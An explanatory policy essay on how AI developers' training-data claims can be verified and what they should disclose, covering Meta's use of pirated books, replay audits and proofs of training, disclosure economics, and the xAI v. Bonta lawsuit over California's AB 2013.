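A company's own records are often better evidence of what it trained a model on than the model itself. Records from a lawsuit by authors against Meta showed that Meta had used pirated books from the site Library Genesis to train Llama models. Meta had publicly described Llama 3's data as coming from "publicly available" sources. That was arguably true, since anyone can download from a pirate site, but few readers would have guessed that the phrase covered pirated books. Meta argued that training on the books was fair use, but that argument is about whether the training was legal, not whether the description was clear.

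Regulators that can demand documents, such as the EU's AI Office, can make the same kind of check without a lawsuit. They could also compare the data a developer declares with the computing power it used. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb used for GPT-3. If data-centre records showed 9 × 10²⁴, the regulator could ask what the other 3 × 10²⁴ were for. They might have been used for repeated passes through the data, reinforcement learning or an undeclared dataset. But this comparison would not reveal an undeclared collection of a billion tokens, which would add only 0.01% to the training computation.

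Documents can confirm that a developer bought, downloaded or processed a dataset, but they can't prove that it used nothing else, because employees may not have recorded everything or the company may have withheld a file. Employees can point investigators to what is missing. The European Commission opened a channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it might not protect those who report a false statement about ordinary training data.

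Insiders' claims need checking too. After the Llama 4 launch, an anonymous writer who claimed to have resigned from Meta alleged that the company had included test questions in the model's training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true". Nine months later, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account supports the complaint about selective reporting but not the anonymous claim about training on test questions. LeCun was senior, but he did not work in the part of Meta that built Llama 4.

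### Audits and proofs of training

An independent auditor could compare the developer's public statements with its full training records, but would still need to know that the records were genuine. A developer can make later changes to the records detectable by publishing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that uses hashes to link the list of training documents, the starting parameters and each later stage. Its checks can show that nobody has altered the ledger, but not that the training happened as recorded, because the developer could have entered false information from the start.

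An auditor can test a developer's training records by repeating part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over its data, code and saved copies of the model. A model tends to predict text unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor can check whether each saved copy does this for the data it was supposedly just trained on. In experiments with a version of GPT-2, these checks needed about 1.3% as much computing power as the training itself, and they detected records that joined two training runs together or listed data that hadn't been used.

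Undeclared data is harder to catch because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on private data first and then on the declared dataset. Choi and colleagues could detect added data by repeating the affected stretch of training and getting a different model, but they could miss a modest addition in a few places. Their method also requires the order of the data to be fixed in advance, so that the developer can't invent a matching history afterwards. The order can't be fixed in advance in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data as it trains, so the method can't check one of the main sources of coding and reasoning skills.

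The chance of catching a developer depends on how much it changed. If it tampered with 10% of the stretches and the auditor repeated 20 at random, the auditor would find at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If a developer tampered with one stretch of training in a thousand, the chance of detecting the tampering would be only 2%. Auditors can focus on suspicious stretches instead. *ReplayAudit* (2026) found that this saved work when a developer had changed the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), but wasted checks when the developer had skipped updates. Passing such an audit shows that the checked stretches match the sealed records, not that the whole history is correct.

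*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to check every step of pre-training. Two computers can get slightly different results from the same training step because they add and round numbers in a different order. The researchers, at the company Gensyn, fixed the order of all calculations and data, then released the dataset, the code and copies of the model saved frequently during training. Anyone with an ordinary computer can repeat one step and should get exactly the same numbers.

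Auditors can show that the declared data alone produced the model if, between them, they repeat every training step from the random starting point. A developer could hide a few harmful documents in any steps they skip. Gensyn's model has 1.6 billion parameters, and making its training exactly repeatable made it about five times slower than with the usual software. The model also did worse on benchmarks than a similar open model, partly because Gensyn could afford only about a tenth as much training data.

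Open-1B's data is public, but most developers want to keep theirs secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the information that went into it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was trained on that dataset, and then answers an auditor's questions about them. A publisher could in principle learn whether its article was in the committed dataset without seeing anything else.

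These proofs of training are still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image model, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The paper's own method instead proves a model's test score. The developer commits to a fixed model, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves the score without revealing the model's parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds.

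This could prevent a developer from submitting one model to a leaderboard and releasing another, or from adjusting a model after seeing the questions. It can't show what the model trained on, and the auditor still has to choose questions that weren't in the training data.

Even a complete proof of training wouldn't establish where the data came from. If a developer labelled a rival model's answers as the work of its own staff, the proof would confirm that the developer trained on those answers, but it wouldn't reveal that the label was false. To find the lie, an auditor would need the contracts, payment records and emails that show where the answers came from.

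## Whether the public has a claim to this information

Auditing training records costs money and can expose secrets, and even a short public statement takes staff time. A developer can fairly ask why it owes the public any of this. Wanting to know something doesn't create a duty to reveal it, since people would also like to know their neighbours' salaries. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person has a right when some part of their well-being is a good enough reason to place a duty on someone else. To meet this standard, the case for disclosure needs five premises:

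1. People face risks, or have rights, that depend on how a model gained its abilities.
2. They can't find this out for themselves.
3. Competition won't make developers reveal it.
4. Telling the public achieves something that telling a regulator doesn't.
5. The benefits are greater than the costs.

The argument can support a duty to disclose some facts about a model's origins but not others, because a premise can be true of only some of those facts.

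### What people have at stake

Some people's rights depend directly on what a developer used to train a model. A novelist can object to a developer copying their book even if the model never quotes it. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action that accuses xAI of training Grok on abusive sexual images Grok had generated, including images of children. If the accusation is true, the training itself wronged the victims, whatever Grok produced later.

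Most people's interest is less direct. A hospital suffers the same damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack whether the model learned its skills from security papers or from a teacher model. xAI makes a similar point about consumers in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), arguing that they care about how well a model performs and would learn more from tests of its output than from a list of datasets.

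The origins of a model's capabilities often don't matter to buyers or to people the model could harm. But they matter to buyers when they change what a test result means, as when the training data overlaps with the test data. They matter to people who could be harmed when they help someone predict or prevent the next dangerous ability. A hospital, for example, benefits if somebody competent knows where a model's skill came from, even if the hospital doesn't.

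### What people can find out alone

Outsiders can discover some facts without a law requiring disclosure. A website's owner can see a crawler's name in the server logs, a buyer can test a model on the buyer's own tasks, and one developer identified Composer 2's base model within hours. A duty to disclose such facts mostly saves people from repeating each other's work.

It is much harder to find out whether a developer trained on a particular text, because the available tests are unreliable. Even a lawsuit may not settle it. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta, facing a copyright claim, identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge thought it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used no others. These plaintiffs had lawyers and a court that could order Meta to answer, which an illustrator with a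 single drawing to protect usually doesn't have.

Outsiders have even less chance of learning whether a developer intended an ability, since the evidence is in its own plans and training records.

### Why competition may not reveal it

If buyers value this information, good developers might publish it, and buyers might distrust those that don't. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) show that under certain conditions this pressure makes almost every seller disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

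Suppose five models differ only in how far train-test overlap has inflated their scores. Their ratings run from 1 (badly inflated) to 5 (not inflated), and each developer can disclose its rating or stay silent, but can't lie. If nobody discloses, buyers assume the average, which is 3. The developers rated 4 and 5 therefore gain by disclosing. Buyers can now work out that the silent developers are rated 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the developer rated 3 discloses as well. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, which gives the developer rated 2 a reason to disclose. Only the developer rated 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its rating from its silence.

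Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this reasoning in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more when the guess was accurate, and the first player earned more when it was high. The informed players usually revealed high numbers and hid low ones, but when they said nothing, the guessers on average guessed too high. The guessers became more suspicious only after repeated feedback on their errors.

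Trusting buyers can protect bad sellers. In the example of the five developers, suppose half the buyers always treat silence as a 3, while the other half reason correctly. If the developers rated 1 and 2 stay silent, the careful buyers value them at 1.5, and the average across all buyers is 2.25. The developer rated 2 does better by staying silent, so unravelling stops before that developer discloses.

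In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the US made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings had carried labels voluntarily, but many of the fattier ones had not. Once every bottle needed a label, the fattiest dressings lost sales, which suggests that shoppers had not fully understood what a missing label meant.

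Several of the theory's other conditions also don't hold for AI developers. Buyers usually can't verify what a developer discloses, so they may be unable to tell a false denial from a true one. Some developers also haven't checked for overlap. If half of them haven't, and buyers can't tell which, the developers rated 1 and 2 can stay silent and pass as developers who haven't checked. The silent group's average rating is then about 2.6, so the developer rated 2 looks better by not disclosing. If all developers had a duty to check, those with low ratings could no longer pass as unchecked.

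A developer may also have different reasons for withholding information when readers would react to it differently. A developer that doesn't list its training books may be hiding them from publishers, even if the list would impress a hospital.

Large customers have a real alternative to regulation because they can demand answers before signing a contract, but a novelist or a potential victim of a cyberattack has no contract to negotiate. Judging by the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, large customers' bargaining power hasn't produced public answers about overlap.

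### What publication adds to regulation

Regulators can demand more detail than a developer could safely publish, and they can keep it confidential. A developer might therefore offer to disclose everything to the EU's AI Office and nothing to the public. This is probably the best arrangement for the design of a training task that taught a model a dangerous skill.

For other facts, disclosure only to the regulator leaves too much in its hands. The AI Office can't decide for a publisher whether to license its books or sue. The public also needs some information to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. Researchers could expose the selective reporting of antidepressant trials because the FDA had published its reviews. Regulators can also change their minds, as US health officials did when they abolished the model card rule for hospital software.

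The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing some kinds of training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether developers have removed them. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment gives some support to the claim that removing data is a good safeguard. The need to verify the removal is a reason to let someone check, but that could be a regulator or auditor rather than the public. A developer could answer California's question about data cleaning by saying that it filters harmful content, which wouldn't show that the filter worked.

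### Benefits and costs

In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to deploy a model, a truthful statement about overlap was worth $30,000. If 200 companies faced the same choice, the statement would be worth $6 million to them in total, although the developer would have to prepare it only once.

xAI argued that California's law would force it to locate, catalogue and summarise the data behind every model it had released since 2022, including models that few people still use, and that this gets more expensive as models age. Against this, Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their statements without apparent difficulty. That is good evidence that a vague statement is cheap. It isn't evidence that a detailed one would be.

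### Four grounds for disclosure

People who defend disclosure often list several reasons for it together. The reasons support different facts, and some of them don't require publication:

| Ground | Who relies on it | Facts it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and consumer choice | Users and business buyers | Use of customers' conversations, the base model, train-test overlap | It is weak if buyers have no comparable alternative |
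| Rights-holders' claims | Authors, publishers and people whose data developers used | Whether a particular work or record is in the data | A private answer may be enough |
| Third-party safety | Regulators, auditors and insurers, on behalf of possible victims | Training tasks close to dangerous abilities, and whether filters worked | The details can stay confidential |
| Democratic oversight | Voters, journalists and lawmakers | How developers generally obtain abilities, and how well they understand them | It rarely needs the recipe for a particular model |

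California defends its law mainly on the first ground. It told the appeals court that the summaries help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project compares the summaries to ingredient labels. But a label helps only people who can pick another product, and AI users may not have that choice.

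California's law gives rights-holders less than they need. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator may learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it, which would be a lead. But the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

The democratic argument is the broadest. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its *xAI v. Bonta* brief (2026) that developers control the information about their systems, and that people need it as citizens as well as consumers. Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined another brief supporting the law. But the democratic argument could justify questions about almost any powerful industry. It is more persuasive when voters or lawmakers face a particular decision, such as whether to restrict distillation,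 and can't make it sensibly without the facts.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI says this definition covers the sources and sizes of its datasets and the methods it uses to clean them. In its example, most developers might collect court opinions from the courts' websites, while one also uses the legal site Justia or builds a collection of briefs. If that developer had to name its sources, rivals could copy them.

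A developer would lose by disclosing its data sources, but part of its loss would be a gain to its rivals and their customers, who would get better models. Society would lose if developers responded by spending less on finding good data. How much they would cut back depends on how long a source would have stayed secret without disclosure, and nobody seems to have measured this.

Rivals already know some of this information. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", as quoted in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Researchers also move between companies. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former employees had allegedly taken with them. A judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret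 Case Against OpenAI*), so the dismissal doesn't show whether any leaked.

Some of these facts are more valuable to a rival than others. A rival gains almost nothing from learning a crawler's name or that a developer used more than 10 trillion tokens. It gains more from a list of data vendors, because it could approach the same ones. The proportions of the data and the design of training tasks are the most valuable, since developers find them through expensive experiments, such as those DeepMind ran for Gopher.

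Information that explains where a model's abilities come from can also help rivals copy them. A list of datasets gives a rival hundreds of things it could copy, but a finding that one small dataset produced a model's debugging skill identifies the one worth copying. Facts about overlap between training data and test questions are an exception, because they help a buyer interpret a score without helping a rival match it. The name of a base model is usually safe to disclose too, at least when anyone can download that model.

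### Dangerous detail

Explaining how an ability arose can also help someone reproduce it. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes software that designed possible medicines and normally penalised toxic molecules. When the researchers changed it to reward toxicity, in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. A one-sentence explanation of where this ability came from gives away most of the method, though a reader would still need the software, the data and a way to make the chemicals.

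By contrast, Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview's security skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning gives an attacker nothing to copy. Saying whether training included tasks on exploiting software flaws would reveal little more, because any capable developer could guess that such practice helps. Publishing the tasks and the software that grades them, however, could save another team months of work.

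Disclosing details about data filters carries a similar risk. A developer that releases an open model could safely publish how much biology text it removed and how the model then performed on tests. If it also published the list of removed documents, it would tell an attacker what to train the model on.

Experts don't always agree about what is too dangerous to publish. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, it reviewed revised versions and supported full publication, though the vote on one was only 12 to 6. AI developers make similar judgements about their own work, but they also have a commercial reason to withhold information. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's training details. If safety is the real reason for withholding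 a fact, a developer should be willing to give it to a regulator in confidence.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI's legal challenge to California's training data law, AB 2013, tests the trade secret objection and raises another, that the state can't force a company to speak. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short statement about its data, which it said gave away no secrets. It then asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

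xAI's property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property. Monsanto had given regulators data about its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted it knowing that the government might disclose it. xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that threatened to make public the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

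Timing therefore affects the strength of xAI's claim. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, and the governor signed it in September 2024. Sokhansanj thinks the law's application to earlier models could strengthen the claim. By the same reasoning, the claim should be stronger for the data used to train Grok-1 and Grok-2, which xAI released before the governor signed the law, than for data it acquired afterwards.

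The free speech claim relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Much depends on which of three tests the court applies:

| Test | What the state has to show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The district court |
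| *Zauderer* review | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome | California and many of its supporters |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure.

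xAI argued for strict scrutiny on two grounds. AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, and the law exempts systems for security, aircraft and national defence, which xAI called discrimination between viewpoints. It also claimed that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing data the state considers biased. It relied partly on a 2024 ruling for X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns, against a California law that required reports on content moderation. Those reports covered contested subjects such as hate speech, whereas AB 2013 mostly asks for facts about a product. Sokhansanj considers the argument from the exemptions weak.

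Finally, xAI called the law too vague to follow, since a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land, he accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because the company had no intention of disclosing more and California wouldn't rule out enforcement. But he found that xAI hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough. It never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

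On free speech, the judge treated the summaries as likely commercial speech because they inform people deciding whether to use a product, and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. The language about biased data came from a union federation's advocacy, not from the law or a legislator. But there wasn't yet enough evidence to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point. The vagueness claim also failed at this stage, partly because xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

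xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Computer scientists and advocacy groups replied that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)).

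The judges heard the case on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The judges had not ruled by November 28. Meanwhile, the law remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings.

To defend the law on free speech grounds, California has to show that the summaries contain enough to help consumers. But to defend it on property grounds, the state stresses that they are too general to reveal a secret. It can make both arguments only by relying on facts that matter more to consumers than to rivals, such as whether the data includes personal information. Sokhansanj notes that xAI's property claim would be much weaker if the state accepted statements as general as OpenAI's. Accepting them would make the law easier to defend in court, but the summaries would be less useful to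 readers.

xAI's own conduct in Europe weakens part of its case. By July 2026, while the appeal was under way, it had published an EU training-content summary for Grok 4.5. As Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, describes, xAI ticked the top size range for text, images, audio and video and answered "yes" to all six types of data source. Those broad facts can no longer be secrets. xAI can still argue that California might demand more, and complying with a European law doesn't waive its right to free speech in the US.

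### The climate ruling and what could follow

Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two other California disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably violates the First Amendment by requiring those companies to report indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and customers, and by requiring companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their financial risks from climate change. In *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Stempel (2026) called the result a partial victory for the business groups that had sued.

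The split suggests a possible distinction for AI. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to estimate its suppliers' emissions and judge future risks. Similarly, a developer knows which datasets it bought and which teacher models it used, but can often only estimate how much each contributed to an ability. If the court makes the same distinction, a law that requires records would be legally safer than one that requires explanations. The comparison is imperfect because AB 2013 concerns a product that consumers choose, while the climate laws concern whole companies.

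A broad win for xAI would affect more than training data rules. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that strict scrutiny could threaten the safety reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue and cause delays. A ruling on property or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws, since SB 53, for example, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Ben Rashkovich, the lawyer Transformer quotes most, expects California to win, but he works for a group that supports the state. xAI also sued Colorado in April over that state's AI law, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

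### Which facts the argument covers

The courts will decide what a state may require, which is a separate question from what developers owe the public. The five premises give different answers for different facts:

| Fact | Do people have a stake? | Is it hard to find out? | Will competition fail to reveal it? | Does publication add something? | Is it worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-test overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
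| Base and teacher models | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Whether a particular work or person's data was used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a private answer may do | Depends on the cost of a search service |
| Whether training included tasks close to a dangerous ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since regulators need it most | Yes, for a short answer |
| How much each source contributed to an ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the estimate is reliable |
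| Data proportions, filter lists and task designs | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Seldom |
| Broad ranges for the amount of data | Barely | Yes | Sometimes | Little | Cheap, but of little benefit |

Developers will object most to naming teacher models, because doing so could reveal that they broke another company's terms. But hiding a breach of contract is a poor reason to keep customers and insurers from learning which products might share a flaw. Developers have a better objection to publishing their data proportions, because rivals would get the results of expensive experiments while most readers would have no use for the information.

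## What a public statement should contain

Most of the disclosure schemes researchers have proposed for AI developers would cover what went into a model and what it can do, but not which inputs produced which abilities. The schemes differ most over who should see the information about training.

### What the proposals ask for

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the public the most information. Its model is the regular reports in which social media companies list government requests and removed posts. Every developer would answer the same 100 questions about the resources behind a model, the model itself and how people use it. A developer that withheld an answer would leave the field in the report so that readers could see the gap, and would explain the omission where possible. For 82 of the questions, at least one of ten large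 developers had already published an answer by 2023. But a developer could answer all 100 without explaining where any particular ability came from.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers send information about training only to governments. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports and evidence of dangerous abilities. The public would receive nothing directly. Their biosecurity list includes all biology-related training data and any method the developer used to improve particular biological skills, so it comes closer than the other proposals to covering how an ability arose.

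The same list shows how hard it is to divide information by topic. Only governments would see the training data itself, but decisions about whether to include dangerous biology papers count as safety measures, so rival developers would see those too. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Dividing the information by level of detail is easier. A developer would tell the public that it removed papers on a subject, without saying which ones.

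In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that developers report before a large training run begins. They would describe the data and give the dates, the expected computing power and the abilities they expect the model to have. Outsiders could check whether these details are consistent, and later whether the forecast was right. Companies may regard most of these facts as commercially sensitive, and Belfield often leaves open whether they should go to the public or only to governments.

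*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register that developers would have to join before releasing a powerful model. They would report the amount, type and origin of the training data, and the computing power they used, including in post-training. Most of the register would be confidential, but anyone could look up whether a model was on it, and businesses would have to check before using one. Regulators would learn a good deal about what went into each model, but not which inputs mattered for a given ability.

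*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological skills, developed with advice from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include stating the exact model version, how the testers drew out its best performance, and what result would disprove their conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen it. STREAM doesn't require developers to say where a skill came from, but they can't explain a change in ability that their tests fail to detect.

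The way a test is scored can hide a new model's improvement over an older one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its model o3 and the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When the test's maker required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement to explain. Reed and colleagues also found that none of three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, though all three predate the STREAM reporting standard.

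Governments have since adopted parts of these schemes. The EU now divides information between regulators and the public, and regulators get most of the detail about training. In the US, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that some of the proposals were meant to build on, but voluntary testing has grown. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let a Commerce Department centre test their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Testing can show what a model can do, but government testers would need training records to find out why.

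### Announcing an ability without explaining it

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that a developer tell the public when it first observes a "novel and major capability" in a model. The proposal deliberately doesn't require the developer to explain how the model gained the capability. The developer's own safety plan would define what counts as major, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company. The proposal's two writers, whom Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* identifies as the AI governance researchers Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, had disagreed about a California AI safety bill and were looking for common ground.

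A statement that says what a model can do, but not where its abilities came from, protects trade secrets and avoids showing attackers how to reproduce those abilities. A developer can announce a test result the day it sees one, while a reliable explanation might take months of experiments. Outsiders with access to the model can also check whether an ability exists much more easily than they can check where it came from. If most explanations would be guesses, leaving them out also avoids misleading people.

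Omitting a capability's origin would hurt readers whose decisions depend on it. A buyer wouldn't know whether the model had seen the test questions, an insurer couldn't tell which other products shared a teacher model, and a regulator would have little basis for predicting whether the next model would have the same ability. If the announcement were anonymous, customers wouldn't know whether it concerned the model they used. A developer could also avoid announcing anything by setting a high threshold in its safety plan.

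Ball and Kokotajlo want developers to publish some information about origins, including the goals and principles they train a model to follow, so that users can tell intended behaviour from unintended. Statements of these goals and principles mostly describe how the model should behave, though, and may not mention a skill such as finding software flaws.

Their design works well as a first warning. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the public deserves disclosure "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed". A developer could announce a dangerous ability immediately and publish what it knows about where the ability came from when it releases the model. The second document would need to be short and specific enough to be worth the effort.

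### Which facts belong in the statement

To explain one ability, a developer can name the kinds of data it thinks mattered, and any known hazard, however small, without listing all its data. A researcher could use this to decide what to study, and another developer to decide what to filter out. Publishing a complete list would help rivals and could bring lawsuits. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might rationally break California's data law, whose penalties reach only $2,500 per violation, to avoid larger copyright claims. Regulators should get the full list and could check it against purchase and download records. Vetted researchers could search the data or study samples under confidentiality agreements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without such information, researchers and auditors find it harder to judge how data affects a model's safety.

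Developers should publish the name and version of each teacher model (a model whose output they used for training) and what it generated, so that insurers and customers can trace flaws the models share. They should do so even if this reveals a breach of another company's terms. Regulators can use contracts, query logs and watermarks to help check these disclosures.

A developer should say whether it wanted the model to have the ability, and whether training included tasks that practised it or something close to it. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls Anthropic's Mythos a general-purpose model trained for a wide range of tasks, and reports that it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skills. That general description doesn't answer either question, because a general-purpose model's training could still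 include thousands of hacking exercises. A regulator deciding whether to order more tests needs to know whether it did, and a one-line public answer would reveal little about the exercises themselves. The developer should give the exercises and the software that grades them only to the regulator, who can check the public answer against them.

Train-test overlap matters most to buyers deciding whether to trust a score. The developer should publish the overlap figures for each test but not the questions, since publishing the questions would put them into other models' training data. An auditor could repeat the developer's search for overlap.

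Buyers also need to know how much the scaffold and computing power contributed, to decide what to install and how much to spend on running it. The public statement should give scores for the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one, along with the number of attempts and the budget per task. These tests cost far less than training another model. If the scaffold is designed for attacking computers, the developer should describe its tools in general terms and let vetted researchers repeat the tests.

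The date when the developer first noticed an ability shows how much warning the developer gave. Software companies can use an early notice to decide which products to secure first, and a regulator can see whether the developer reported promptly. But publishing the date may reveal an unreleased model to rivals or attract thieves. The developer should tell a regulator about a dangerous ability immediately, and the regulator can check the date against test logs. The developer should tell the public at the same time if the ability is major, and otherwise when it releases the model.

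A forecast helps a regulator decide how much warning to expect next time and how often to test a model during training. Publishing a forecast before training could reveal a company's plans, so the developer could file it with the regulator first and publish it with the result. The regulator should keep every forecast so that a developer can't file several and publish only the most accurate one.

Finally, a developer should state how confident it is in its explanation. This takes little effort and helps readers judge how far to rely on the rest of the statement. A regulator can then check whether the evidence, including any experiments that went against the explanation, justifies that confidence.

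The three audiences would get different levels of detail:

| Fact | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Kinds of data that probably mattered, and known hazards | Samples or a search tool | Full list, with suppliers and proportions |
| Teacher models | Names, versions and what each wrote | Samples of their output | Contracts, query logs and amounts |
| Targeted training | Whether the ability was a goal, and whether training practised it | Types of task | The tasks and graders |
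| Train-test overlap | Amount, search method and score without it | Access to repeat the search | Full results |
| Scaffold and computing power | Scores in both scaffolds, attempts and budget | Access to the scaffold | Full test settings and total training compute |
| When the developer noticed | Month, or an immediate notice if the ability is major | Scores during training | Immediate notice if the ability is dangerous |
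| Whether the developer predicted it | Forecast and result | Forecasting method | Every forecast, before training |
| Confidence in the explanation | How sure the developer is, and why | Supporting evidence | All experiments, including failed ones |

### A vague statement and a useful one

Companies' answers about training vary widely in usefulness, even when they are short. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) gives examples of what companies told public bodies that were considering their AI products. A maker of object-detection software wrote that it used in-house and commercial data, collected with "proprietary methods", and that it exceeded the industry's best practice. That answer received the lowest of three scores. The maker of a writing assistant received the highest for explaining that it trained on a random sample of text from free personal accounts, with identifying details removed.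 Its answer isn't technical, but a city employee could use it to decide against pasting a draft into a free account.

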